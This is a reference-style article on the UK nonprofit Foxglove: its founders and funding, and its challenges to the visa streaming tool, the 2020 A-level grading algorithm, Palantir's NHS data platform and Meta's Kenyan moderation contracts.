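# Foxglove: the UK technology-justice legal nonprofit, its founders and its cases

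## Founding, leadership and the first cases against the UK government, 2019 to 2022

Foxglove is a British nonprofit that uses litigation, investigation and public campaigning to challenge how governments and large technology companies use technology. Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded it in June 2019. Its first cases were over software the UK government used to make decisions about people, including a tool that sorted visa applications by risk and a statistical model that set exam grades in 2020. It has since challenged health data contracts, the working conditions of Facebook's moderators and the building of data centres.

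### The organisation

Companies House's *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company* lists Foxglove as a community interest company (CIC) limited by guarantee, incorporated on 14 June 2019. It has no shareholders, and the law requires it to use its assets for the benefit of a community. A CIC cannot be a charity, so it does not get charities' tax reliefs, but it is not bound by charity law's limits on political campaigning. Foxglove's *Director of Legal*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, describes the organisation as "a CIC, not a practising law firm". Foxglove finds the issue, the evidence and the people affected, and directs the litigation, while outside solicitors and barristers act in court.

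Two of the founders, Crider and Dark, had worked at Reprieve, a human rights charity in London. Crider, a lawyer from Texas, spent twelve years there and led a team representing Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*. Dark was Reprieve's head of operations and then chief operating officer of Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, according to Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director*. Curling was a public law solicitor. Companies House filings show that she left the board after five weeks and rejoined in March 2021. In between, she worked on Foxglove's visa case as a solicitor at the firm Leigh Day. Digital Freedom Fund's *Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants v. UK Secretary of State* (2020) lists her first among the legal team.

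Crider's interest in technology grew out of her drone work, where she saw software used to help decide whom a state would kill and watched technology companies win military contracts. She left Reprieve in 2018 and spent some months learning from academics and activists before Dark contacted her. In early 2021 she told an interviewer that the objective was to change society, and that winning a given case was secondary. In line with that aim, Foxglove counts withdrawn policies and forced disclosures as victories, alongside court judgments.

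Foundations pay for most of Foxglove's work. In the year to June 2024 its income was £1,286,684, with 88% from grants and under 5% from public donations, according to its *Report and Accounts* (2025). The Ford Foundation gave £201,220. Three bodies in the Open Society network, which George Soros founded, gave about £269,000, roughly a fifth of the total. Seven people worked at Foxglove, two of them part time. It spent £69,053 on legal expenses and gave £220,850 to partner organisations as sub-grants. The accounts are unaudited, as the law allows for a company of this size.

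Foxglove's income depends on the priorities of a few donors. Luminate, one of the funders, announced that it would end its domestic work in Europe by the end of 2023. In October 2025, the Ford Foundation approved a $460,000 grant, *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab and project support*, which runs to December 2026.

Foxglove's leadership has changed once, in September 2024, when Crider stepped back as a director to work on antimonopoly policy at the Open Markets Institute and the Future of Tech Institute. (The accounts give 31 August as the date of her resignation, and the company register gives 13 September.) Foxglove announced that Dark and Curling would continue as co-executive directors. Alix Dunn also joined the board that September in the new post of non-executive director, responsible for governance and strategic advice but not daily management. Dunn runs Computer Says Maybe,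 a firm that works on technology and society, and had sat on Foxglove's advisory council from the start, according to Foxglove (2024). In January 2026 the three directors were still Dark, Curling and Dunn, according to Endole's *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company*, a digest of official filings. Foxglove advertised in 2026 for a new director of legal, who would report to Curling.

### Judicial review and the pre-action letter

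Most of Foxglove's UK work uses judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. The claimant has to show a legal fault, for example that the body exceeded the powers Parliament gave it, broke a statute such as the Equality Act, or made a decision so unreasonable that the law calls it irrational. A claimant who wins usually gets an order striking down the decision or a declaration that it was unlawful. The body can often make the same decision again by a lawful route.

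Before filing, the claimant's lawyers normally send the public body a pre-action letter, which sets out the claim and asks it to concede. The body usually has fourteen days to reply. If it refuses, the claimant must file promptly, within three months of the decision at the latest, and then needs a judge's permission to proceed to a full hearing. Public bodies also owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to explain how they reached the decision and disclose relevant information, even if it harms their case.

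The early stages of a case appeal to a small organisation because a letter costs little and can bring out facts that a department has kept from the public. It can also lead the defendant to concede, either by giving up the disputed act or by agreeing to terms before judgment. In 2020 a threatened claim led the government to publish its Covid-19 data contracts with technology companies. But a concession sets no precedent for the next department with a similar system, because no court has ruled.

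### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined it at two visa centres. Bolt (2017) explained in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the tool checked each application against a series of yes/no questions and rated it green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. Staff gave it data on known abuses, such as visitors who had broken the conditions of earlier visas. After the rating, an official decided each application.

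The rating determined how much attention an official gave an application. In Croydon the daily benchmark was 75 decisions on green visit applications or 25 on red ones, which allows about six minutes for a green case and seventeen for a red one in a working day of a little more than seven hours. According to Bolt's figures for visit visa applications decided in Croydon in January and February 2017, officials refused under 4% of the 13,560 rated green, about 19% of the 3,662 rated amber and just over half of the 6,421 rated red.

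These numbers alone do not prove bias, since a tool that measured risk well would produce the same pattern. Officials approved nearly half of the red cases, so they were not simply following the colours. For applications to settle in the UK, they approved a larger share of reds (72%) than ambers (62.5%).

The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and bans discrimination based on it, but a minister may authorise officials to examine some nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office said the tool combined a list of nationalities authorised in this way with other criteria, including immigration intelligence and local risk factors. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) describes a larger role for the list, in which a listed nationality meant an automatic red rating and an unlisted one could still push an application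 towards amber or red. The exact weights never became public. When the inspectorate recommended that the Home Office publish as much detail as possible, the department marked the recommendation "accepted" but declined to release anything further, arguing that applicants would manipulate the system and that disclosure would harm relations with other countries.

The claimant was the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity that gives legal help to migrants. EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that Foxglove and JCWI set out to raise £20,000 from the public. The Digital Freedom Fund added €35,702. Foxglove and JCWI filed for judicial review in June 2020.

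JCWI argued first that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, contrary to sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Home Office could rely on the ministerial authorisation in its defence, so the dispute was about what that authorisation covered. It allowed closer examination but did not allow nationality to influence the decision itself. JCWI said the rating gave nationality that influence, because an official who sees a red label tends to give more weight to the evidence that supports it.

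Bolt's inspection supports this argument. An official who approved a red application had to justify it to a senior colleague, while managers did not have to review a decision that agreed with the rating, so refusal was easier. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. But Foxglove slightly overstated the report. It cited Bolt for the claim that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", whereas Bolt warned of a risk that it would, and was especially worried about green applications getting too little scrutiny.

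The second ground was irrationality, based on a feedback loop. Ministers could list a nationality because of a high number of "adverse events", which included earlier visa refusals as well as overstaying or illegal work. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally good applicants, and ordinary scrutiny would lead officials to refuse 100 from each. One country is on the list, and the harsher treatment of red cases raises its refusals to 150. At the next review, that country has 50 more adverse events than the other, though its applicants behaved no differently, and the extra events help keep it on the list. Foxglove also argued that the Home Office had never carried out the data protection impact assessment required by law.

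Before any hearing, government lawyers said in a letter of 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August while it redesigned it. In the meantime, officials would ignore nationality and sort applications by facts about the person, such as previous travel. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the redesign was due by 30 October and would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, with equality and data protection assessments to follow. The department denied that the tool was discriminatory and did not accept Foxglove's description of it as "speedy boarding for white people", according to BBC News' *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*.

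Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called this the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm. The Home Office conceded the case, and JCWI did not get the declaration it had sought that the tool was unlawful, so whether a ministerial authorisation can cover this kind of scoring remains an open question in law. The practical gain lasted longer than the word "suspend" suggested. EIN reported that an "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the tool in 2020, and it was still sorting visit visa applications when inspectors returned in the winter of 2022–23 for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations*.

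### The A-level grading model

Ten days after the Home Office's letter, an algorithm affected a much larger group of people, A-level pupils in England. Pupils take these exams at about 18, and universities use the results to choose students. The government had cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. For each subject, it asked schools for the grade that teachers thought each pupil would have got and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. As Ofqual expected, the teachers' grades were generous. About 38% were A or A*, compared with about 25% of actual grades in 2019.

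Ofqual's technical report, published on results day, 13 August, set out the correction. The model first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject:

Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)Cₖⱼ + rⱼ(Cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

- Pₖⱼ is the share of this year's pupils at school j who will get grade k.
- Cₖⱼ is the share who got grade k at that school in recent years, usually 2017 to 2019.
- qₖⱼ is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's pupils, given their earlier exam results (for most, the GCSEs they took at 16).
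- pₖⱼ is the same prediction for the school's pupils in those recent years.
- rⱼ is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match to them.

The formula reduces to Cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ), which is the school's past results, adjusted up or down if that year's group had done better or worse at GCSE than earlier groups. The model then assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. A last step adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of earlier years. For large classes, the model did not use the grades teachers had proposed.

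In an invented example, a class of 20 is at a school where nobody has had an A* in three years and 5% of pupils have had an A. This year's group is slightly stronger, so its predicted share of A* grades is 5%, against 3% for the earlier groups, and Ofqual has matched 90% of the pupils. The A* share is 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.018, or about a third of one pupil, so nobody gets an A*. If the predictions for grade A have not changed, its share stays at 5%, or one pupil. The best student in the class gets that A, even if the teachers were certain of an A* and the student's GCSEs were the best in the county. Those GCSEs count only as one twentieth of the class's record.

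Small classes were partly or wholly exempt from this. A school that enters four pupils a year for Latin has too few past results to predict grades from, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone for classes of around five or fewer and blended the two methods for classes of up to about fifteen. The statistical reasoning was sound, but it left generous grades in place in small classes, which are more common at private schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

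The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades in England, 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more. Foxglove acted for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old A-level student from west London, whom Dark names in *Q&A with Foxglove's Martha Dark*. The pre-action letter argued that Ofqual had exceeded its powers, because Parliament had set it up to regulate grades that reflect what a pupil knows and can do, and the model's grades reflected where the pupil went to school. The letter also relied on equality law and on data protection law, which requires personal data to be processed accurately and fairly and restricts purely automated decisions. Ofqual's public defence was that uncorrected grades would be unfair to pupils in other years and would lose their meaning for universities.

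On 17 August, four days after results day, Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, abandoned the model and let pupils keep the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. Foxglove describes "taking down" the algorithm in seven days, so it must be counting from before the results came out.

Foxglove's part in this is hard to establish and was probably smaller than that phrase implies. The Scottish government had dropped its own similar system on 11 August. Pupils were demonstrating outside the education ministry, Conservative MPs were complaining to their own ministers, and on 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals and withdrew them within hours. Other groups had also sent legal letters. The legal points were serious, and the threat of litigation gave ministers another reason to move quickly, but no claim reached a hearing and the reversal was a political decision.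 The Open Markets Institute's *Cori Crider* describes Foxglove as having "won" the first legal challenge to a grading algorithm. In its 2026 job advertisement, Foxglove says more cautiously that it "helped make grading fair".

### Ministers' WhatsApp messages

Dark said in the Luminate interview that Foxglove had "yet to lose a case against the government over a discriminatory algorithm". That was accurate, though neither the visa case nor the A-level case had gone to judgment. A third early challenge went to judgment, and Foxglove's side lost.

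During the pandemic, ministers and officials conducted much government business on WhatsApp and similar services, sometimes on private phones or with messages set to delete automatically. Foxglove supported All the Citizens, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and democracy, in a judicial review of the practice. The High Court heard it together with a claim by the Good Law Project, another campaigning legal group.

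The claimants' main argument was based on section 3 of the Public Records Act 1958, which requires departments to arrange for the selection and safekeeping of records that deserve permanent preservation. They said departments cannot select from messages that have already been deleted, so the duty to select must include a duty to keep records until someone has looked at them. They also argued that ministers had broken the government's own written policies, under which they were supposed to avoid private accounts and copy important messages into the official record.

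The court dismissed the claims in April 2022. It held that the Act requires departments to make arrangements but largely lets them decide the content. The judges found nothing in section 3 that obliges officials to keep every message until a reviewer has seen it, and they did not think Parliament had intended so heavy a burden. On the second argument, they held that the policies were internal guidance on running a department. Courts will often hold a public body to a published policy on how it treats the public, but these policies gave outsiders no rights that a court could enforce. The Court of Appeal dismissed the Good Law Project's appeal that December.

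The messages were the subject of another case in 2023, when the Cabinet Office tried and failed to stop the official Covid-19 inquiry from demanding Boris Johnson's unedited WhatsApps. That ruling concerned the inquiry's statutory powers to require documents and left the 2022 decision on automatic deletion in place.

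## NHS patient data and Palantir, 2020 to 2026

Foxglove's longest campaign concerns Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses data from many sources. The company's customers include the US military and immigration authorities. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) dates the campaign to 2020, when Palantir first won work in the NHS.

### The Covid-19 Datastore

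In March 2020 NHS England began building the Covid-19 Datastore to bring together figures on hospital beds, ventilators, staff absence and the spread of the virus. Palantir supplied its software for £1. The government published the contracts that June, after Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy threatened to sue.

In December 2020 NHS England signed a two-year, £23 million deal with Palantir that also allowed work unrelated to the pandemic, such as planning for Brexit. openDemocracy, with Foxglove's support, filed for judicial review in February 2021. It argued that, before signing, NHS England should have consulted the public and assessed how this longer and broader deal would affect patients' privacy. The NHS replied that it had completed a data protection impact assessment in April 2020 and would publish an update.

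The government conceded the case at the end of March 2021, promising not to extend Palantir's contract beyond the pandemic without consulting the public. But Palantir kept the £23 million contract and could compete for later ones. No court ruled on whether NHS England should have consulted anyone.

### The 2021 plan to collect GP data

Weeks later, Foxglove challenged a different project, in which Palantir had no announced role. In May 2021 NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, said that on 1 July it would start copying GP data into a central collection for planning and research. It would replace names and NHS numbers with codes, which it could convert back in some circumstances. Patients had about six weeks to opt out, and many had never heard of the plan.

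Foxglove sent a pre-action letter for a coalition that included the Doctors' Association UK, the National Pensioners Convention and the Conservative MP David Davis. It argued that the collection would break data protection law because patients had too little information and time to make a choice. On 8 June the government postponed the collection to September, and in July it dropped the start date altogether. A minister told GPs that collection would begin only when certain conditions were met, including that patients who opted out late could have their data deleted and that researchers would use the data inside a secure NHS system.

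The halt was a political decision, and the legal letter was one of several pressures behind it. The main doctors' organisations had also asked for a delay, and more than a million people opted out in June alone. In *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023), the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, later blamed poor communication and a lack of trust, and warned that another large rise in opt-outs would seriously damage health research and planning.

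### The Federated Data Platform and its contract

That warning was about the Federated Data Platform (FDP), NHS England's system for connecting data held by different health bodies. To schedule an operation, a hospital may have to check one computer system for the patient's needs and another for a free operating theatre. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes the FDP as a layer above such systems that shows their contents together without copying everything into one central database. Each NHS trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers from data before sending it there.

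NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. Its value is usually given as up to £330 million over seven years, although the MP Martin Wrigley put it at "approaching £500 million" in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2026). According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the contract began in March 2024 and committed NHS England to only three years. NHS England can then extend it by two years, and after that by one year at a time, to March 2031 at the latest. People call the option not to extend in March 2027 "the break clause".

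Under the contract, Palantir may process data only on the instructions of an NHS user, and it may not sell the data or train an AI model on it. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the commercial product on which the platform is built, while NHS England owns the additions it commissions.

In November 2023, soon after the award, Foxglove supported four groups, including the Doctors' Association UK and the patients' group Just Treatment, in threatening judicial review. They argued that NHS England had no basis in existing law for setting up the FDP. NHS England says every use of the platform must comply with existing law, including data protection law. The challenge produced no ruling against the platform, and the contract began four months later. The Good Law Project brought a separate legal action over the transparency of Palantir's contracts, according to the Financial Times article *NHS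 take-up of Palantir data platform rises despite hurdles*.

### The 2026 dispute over benefits

With a decision on the extension due by December 2026, Foxglove turned from the courts to freedom of information requests. Ministers defended the contract by citing its results. In March, Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords that the platform had "enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations" (Hansard, *NHS*, 2026). In April, another health minister, Zubir Ahmed, said in the written answer *NHS* (2026) that the programme had exceeded every target since it went live.

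NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026), updated on 12 June, gave these figures for the period to the end of March:

| Measure | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Additional patients treated in operating theatres | 111,589 | Before and after |
| Days of delay in leaving hospital, patients staying over 7 days | 13.58% fewer | Before and after |
| Patients with cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days | 6.8% average improvement, at two trusts | Before and after |
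| People taken off waiting lists through the list-checking tool | 993,477 | Count of actions |

The last figure, which is the largest, mostly measures the correction of records, because it includes people who had already had treatment, moved away or gone private. Hospitals also correct their lists without the FDP, and NHS England has no baseline for how many entries they removed before they began using it.

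The theatre figure comes from a scheduling tool called the Inpatient Care Coordination Solution. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* gives the formula for each trust:

additional patients = patients treated since adoption − (weekly average before adoption × weeks since adoption)

NHS England then adds up the results for all the trusts. The weekly average covers the six months before the tool was introduced, according to Squirrell's *How we revealed NHS England claims about Palantir's FDP delivering benefit* (2026). The data cover planned operations and exclude trauma cases.

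Suppose a trust treated 200 patients a week before adoption and 210 a week for the two years after it. The formula gives 1,040 additional patients (21,840 − 20,800). The result is the same whether the tool found unused theatre slots, the trust hired more surgeons or a strike had lowered the earlier figure. The total also grows by ten every week even if the trust never improves again, so a rising national total does not mean the benefit is increasing.

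Tim Squirrell, Foxglove's head of strategy, asked for the figures behind the total. The reply, NHS England's *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2026), listed 41 trusts with data to December 2025. Thirteen of them (32%) had treated fewer patients than expected from their earlier weekly averages, by 9,073 in total. The other 28 had treated 119,665 more, giving the net total of 110,592.

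Foxglove's *Our investigation shows a third of NHS trusts using Palantir's FDP tools* (2026) published this finding on 16 June. The finding is accurate, but the falls varied widely. Imperial College Healthcare was 1,616 below its baseline, while the Walton Centre was down by 5 and Gateshead by 27, effectively no change. The gains were more concentrated than the losses. Three trusts (Newcastle, Northampton, and Chelsea and Westminster) accounted for 48,204 of the additional patients, about 40% of all the increases. NHS England cautioned that the trusts had started from different baselines and used the tool for different lengths of time.

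Squirrell accepted that the figures did not show that the FDP had caused any hospital to do fewer operations. Foxglove had no data on hospitals without the tool and could not rule out other causes. Foxglove argued that ministers and Palantir were claiming credit for the increases on the same weak basis. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the platform "enabled" the operations. The breakdown also shows that many hospitals adopted the tool without any increase in planned operations, which the single national total did not show.

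#### NHS England's caveat and the watchdog

On 6 June, ten days before Foxglove published, NHS England added the sentence "We cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect" to its methods page, explaining that other variables had not been controlled for. Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* described this as an admission that the claims were unsubstantiated. On 16 June, Foxglove wrote to the health secretary, James Murray, asking for the benefits page to be withdrawn and ministers' statements to be corrected. Foxglove's *Ministers must correct record on NHS Palantir claims after stats watchdog criticism* reports that the organisation had received no reply by 22 July.

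NHS England explained the change to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which had received complaints from Foxglove and others. NHS England said the earlier version of the page had described a before-and-after comparison and had never claimed to prove causation, and that the new sentence only made this more explicit. It said numerous freedom of information requests had partly prompted the fuller account of its methods. But a few lines above the caveat, the page still made a causal claim, describing the theatre figure as showing "how this product is helping trusts treat more patients".

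The Office for Statistics Regulation published its statement, *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, on 22 July. It welcomed the caveat and said it expected any figures ministers cited to be clear and accurate. NHS England agreed to put a warning on the main benefits page, plan the release of figures for individual trusts and state that it had not verified the hospitals' case studies. The watchdog also said that statisticians should have a stronger role in what NHS England and the health department tell the public. Foxglove called this a "damning report" and renewed its demand that NHS England withdraw the figures. The statement was milder than that, as the watchdog did not find the figures false or ask NHS England to withdraw them.

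#### What a control group adds

A better test compares hospitals that adopted a tool with hospitals that did not, over the same months. If planned operations rose by 5% in both groups, the tool probably made little difference. If they fell by 5% at hospitals with the tool and by 10% at the others, the tool may have helped even though its users did fewer operations than before. So some of Foxglove's 13 trusts could have benefited from the FDP, and some of the 28 others could have gained nothing.

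The Health Foundation (2026), a research charity, made this kind of comparison for OPTICA, the FDP tool that helps staff plan discharges. In a letter to the watchdog, it reported no meaningful difference in delays between trusts with and without the tool. Trusts using OPTICA had been improving gradually before they adopted it and continued at about the same rate afterwards. This could explain NHS England's 13.58% reduction, because when delays are already falling, the average drops from one year to the next even if the tool has no effect. The charity also found that performance had clearly worsened at South Tyneside and Sunderland, which NHS England had presented as a success with a 37% reduction for the longest-staying patients.

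Because the Health Foundation's comparison was not randomised, trusts that chose OPTICA may have differed from the rest in ways its data missed. The comparison tested one tool on one outcome and did not examine operations. The charity said OPTICA might bring other benefits and staff might value it. In August, *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported a reduction in delays of up to 28%, based on NHS data. That figure is the best result and does not show how much the average trust gained.

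NHS England has commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently, starting with the theatre and discharge tools. It says comparison with a control group is difficult because trusts adopted the platform at different times. *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that in November NHS England deleted a list of 137 trusts it had said were benefiting, after 29 of them said they barely used the platform.

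### Palantir's lobbying

On 20 October Foxglove brought its year's research together in a report, which *The reality of Palantir's work with the NHS* (Hegarty, 2026) announced. The report covered the weak evidence for the benefits of Palantir's NHS work and the company's efforts to influence politicians. Three weeks later Foxglove released WhatsApp messages that a senior Palantir executive had sent to Zubir Ahmed in early 2026, while Ahmed was a health minister.

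*WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the executive repeatedly asked for meetings and in February sent a briefing note about the FDP. The note called the logic of joining up GP and hospital data "unarguable". When the government set up the platform in 2023, ministers had assured Parliament that its national version would exclude GP data. The note acknowledged this, conceded that "the politics is not straightforward" and advised the minister to explain the change before opponents could exploit it.

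Linking the records could help doctors treat patients, since a hospital doctor may need to know what a GP has prescribed. Donald Campbell, Foxglove's advocacy director, described Palantir as trying to "hoover up" more personal data, a stronger claim than the note supports. Under the present contract, Palantir would process GP data for the NHS and would gain no right to use it for its own purposes. The messages do show Palantir privately urging a minister to reverse a promise made to Parliament, a change that would make its product more important to the NHS.

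### The extension to 2029

By then, two committees of MPs wanted the contract to end. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use the break clause and either find a British supplier or build a replacement in-house (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The Health and Social Care Committee made a similar recommendation in July, citing public mistrust of Palantir and doubts about the platform's effectiveness, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).

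James Frith, a health minister, announced in Parliament on 16 November 2026 that Palantir's NHS contract would run for two more years, to March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new procurement will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith said the procurement would favour open standards and give more room to British technology, though foreign companies could also bid. A Palantir spokesperson called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS", and the company said it would invest more in the UK.

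The government's reason was continuity of care, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, a page by the doctors' campaign group EveryDoctor. Ten days before the announcement, Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an official review had concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive.

Foxglove called that reasoning "nonsense". Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, pointed to Schedule 8.5 of the contract, which requires Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months after the contract ends. Ministers could therefore have let the term expire in March 2027 without a replacement ready. The government said in a written parliamentary answer that the exit provisions would take effect if the contract ended.

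Foxglove answered the four-month objection, but an early exit would still not have been easy. With an 18-month procurement starting in January 2027, the NHS would have had a supplier in mid-2028 and about nine months of Palantir's support left to move well over a hundred trusts to a new system. With the full 24 months of support, Palantir's software would have stayed in use until March 2029, when the extension expires.

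Ministers gave up a firm end date. The contract still contains two one-year options, and a future government may use one because of the timetable. A procurement that starts in October 2027 and takes 18 months will finish in April 2029, a month after the extension runs out and before any trust has moved its work. Imperial's final report is also due in 2029, so officials will have to write the new contract's requirements without its final findings.

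NHS England says the NHS is not locked in to Palantir, because it can export its data at any time and its own staff run many of the tools. Foxglove says the extension looks like lock-in. The reported review does not settle the question, because four months would be a short time to replace any supplier on this scale. The 2027 procurement will be a better test if other companies can offer a realistic way to move the trusts. Frith did not say whether Palantir would be allowed to bid. According to Foxglove, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the morning of the announcement about how the company would use the two years to improve its position for future contracts.

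## The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama, 2022 to 2026

Foxglove supports three lawsuits in Kenya against Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Content moderators brought two of them, one over working conditions and the other over a mass dismissal. The third concerns hateful posts on Facebook during the war in Ethiopia. Kenyan courts have spent most of the time since 2022 deciding whether they can hear the claims. They have ruled that all three cases can go ahead, but have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

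### Sama, Majorel and the lawyers

From 2019 Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, ran Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi. Its staff reviewed posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa in languages such as Swahili, Amharic and Somali. They used Meta's software and applied Meta's rules, but their contracts were with Sama. Some earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month, according to the Associated Press article *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation, and Meta turned to Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, to take over the work.

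Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer then at the Nairobi firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, has led all three cases. Foxglove helps with the litigation, publicises it and raises money, including for a fund to cover the living expenses of moderators who lost their pay. It is not a party to the cases and does not argue in court.

### Daniel Motaung's case

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. TIME reported that the company fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise. He sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators.

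Motaung alleged irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. He also argued that Sama's job advertisements didn't warn what the work involved, and so tricked people who took the jobs into forced labour. He said that bringing workers to Nairobi from other countries on the same false terms amounted to human trafficking. Mersie (2022) reported that he wanted compensation, an independent human rights audit, and the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees.

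Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In court, it said it had dismissed Motaung lawfully, and that a foreigner living outside Kenya could not sue there on behalf of people he had not named. Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University who has followed the three cases.

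### The dismissed moderators' case

On 10 January 2023 Sama gave the Nairobi moderators notice of redundancy. In March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and many more joined in April. Foxglove and the Associated Press put the total number of plaintiffs at 185. The title of the Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya's April ruling, *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), implies 183. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* gives 186, and TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* gives 187.

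The moderators argued that the redundancies were a sham because Meta still needed the work and was only changing its supplier. They said the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire former Sama workers, which Foxglove describes as blacklisting. They asked for their jobs back, compensation and a declaration that their non-disclosure agreements were invalid.

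Sama replied that it had not singled anyone out, because it was abolishing every moderator's job, and that it had held several consultation meetings. Majorel said that it alone decided whom to recruit and had already hired new staff and begun training them. Meta said it had no part in the redundancies because it was not the moderators' employer.

The moderators did well at first. On 20 March 2023 Justice Nduma Nderi temporarily stopped the dismissals. On 2 June another judge, Byram Ongaya, found that Meta was the moderators' main employer and Sama merely its agent. His orders, which Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) sets out in full, were to last until the end of the case:

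- Meta and Sama could not dismiss the moderators, and contracts about to expire would continue.
- Meta could not give the work to Majorel or anyone else unless the existing moderators kept their jobs on terms at least as good.
- Meta and Majorel could not reject qualified applicants for having worked at Sama.
- Meta and Sama had to provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling", and protect migrant moderators from deportation.

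In August 2023 the two sides agreed to try mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, with a 21-day deadline. The talks collapsed in October, and Mutemi accused the companies of asking for extensions to buy time. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but the court refused in December.

### Meta's defence and the Court of Appeal

The first of Meta's two defences was that it was not in Kenya. One of the two Meta companies in the case has its headquarters in California and the other has its offices in Dublin. Their lawyer said that neither traded in Kenya or had even a "virtual presence" there, and that the Kenyan constitution therefore did not bind them. She added that Kenyan procedure requires a court's permission to serve legal papers on a foreign company, and that Motaung had sued without it.

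Meta's second ground was that Sama had signed the moderators' contracts and accepted that it was their employer. On this view, buying a service does not make a company the employer of its supplier's staff.

Mutemi answered that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax. The Kenyan Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) records that she relied on an Australian case against the American games company Valve, in which the court held that Valve did business in Australia because it had many online customers and steady revenue there. She also pointed out that the moderators had worked in Nairobi, so a Kenyan court would not be reaching beyond its borders. On employment, Motaung had argued that Facebook could not survive without his work.

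The judges allowed the cases to continue on narrower grounds than these. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri declined to remove Meta from Motaung's case, saying that doing so would be "inopportune", according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). Nothias attributes this decision to the argument about Meta's business in Kenya, but the part of the ruling that the appeal judges quoted is about procedure. Gakeri thought it fairer to let Motaung seek permission to serve Meta abroad than to end the claim over a technical failing. Motaung got that permission in January 2024.

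In April 2023, Nderi held in the dismissal case that the dispute was about employment in Kenya, and that it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place physically or online. He left the extent of Meta's liability for trial.

On 20 September 2024, three Court of Appeal judges dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. They held that the labour court had been entitled to step in when the moderators were about to lose their jobs. The ruling, which concerned jurisdiction, allowed the moderators to pursue Meta as well as the outsourcing firms.

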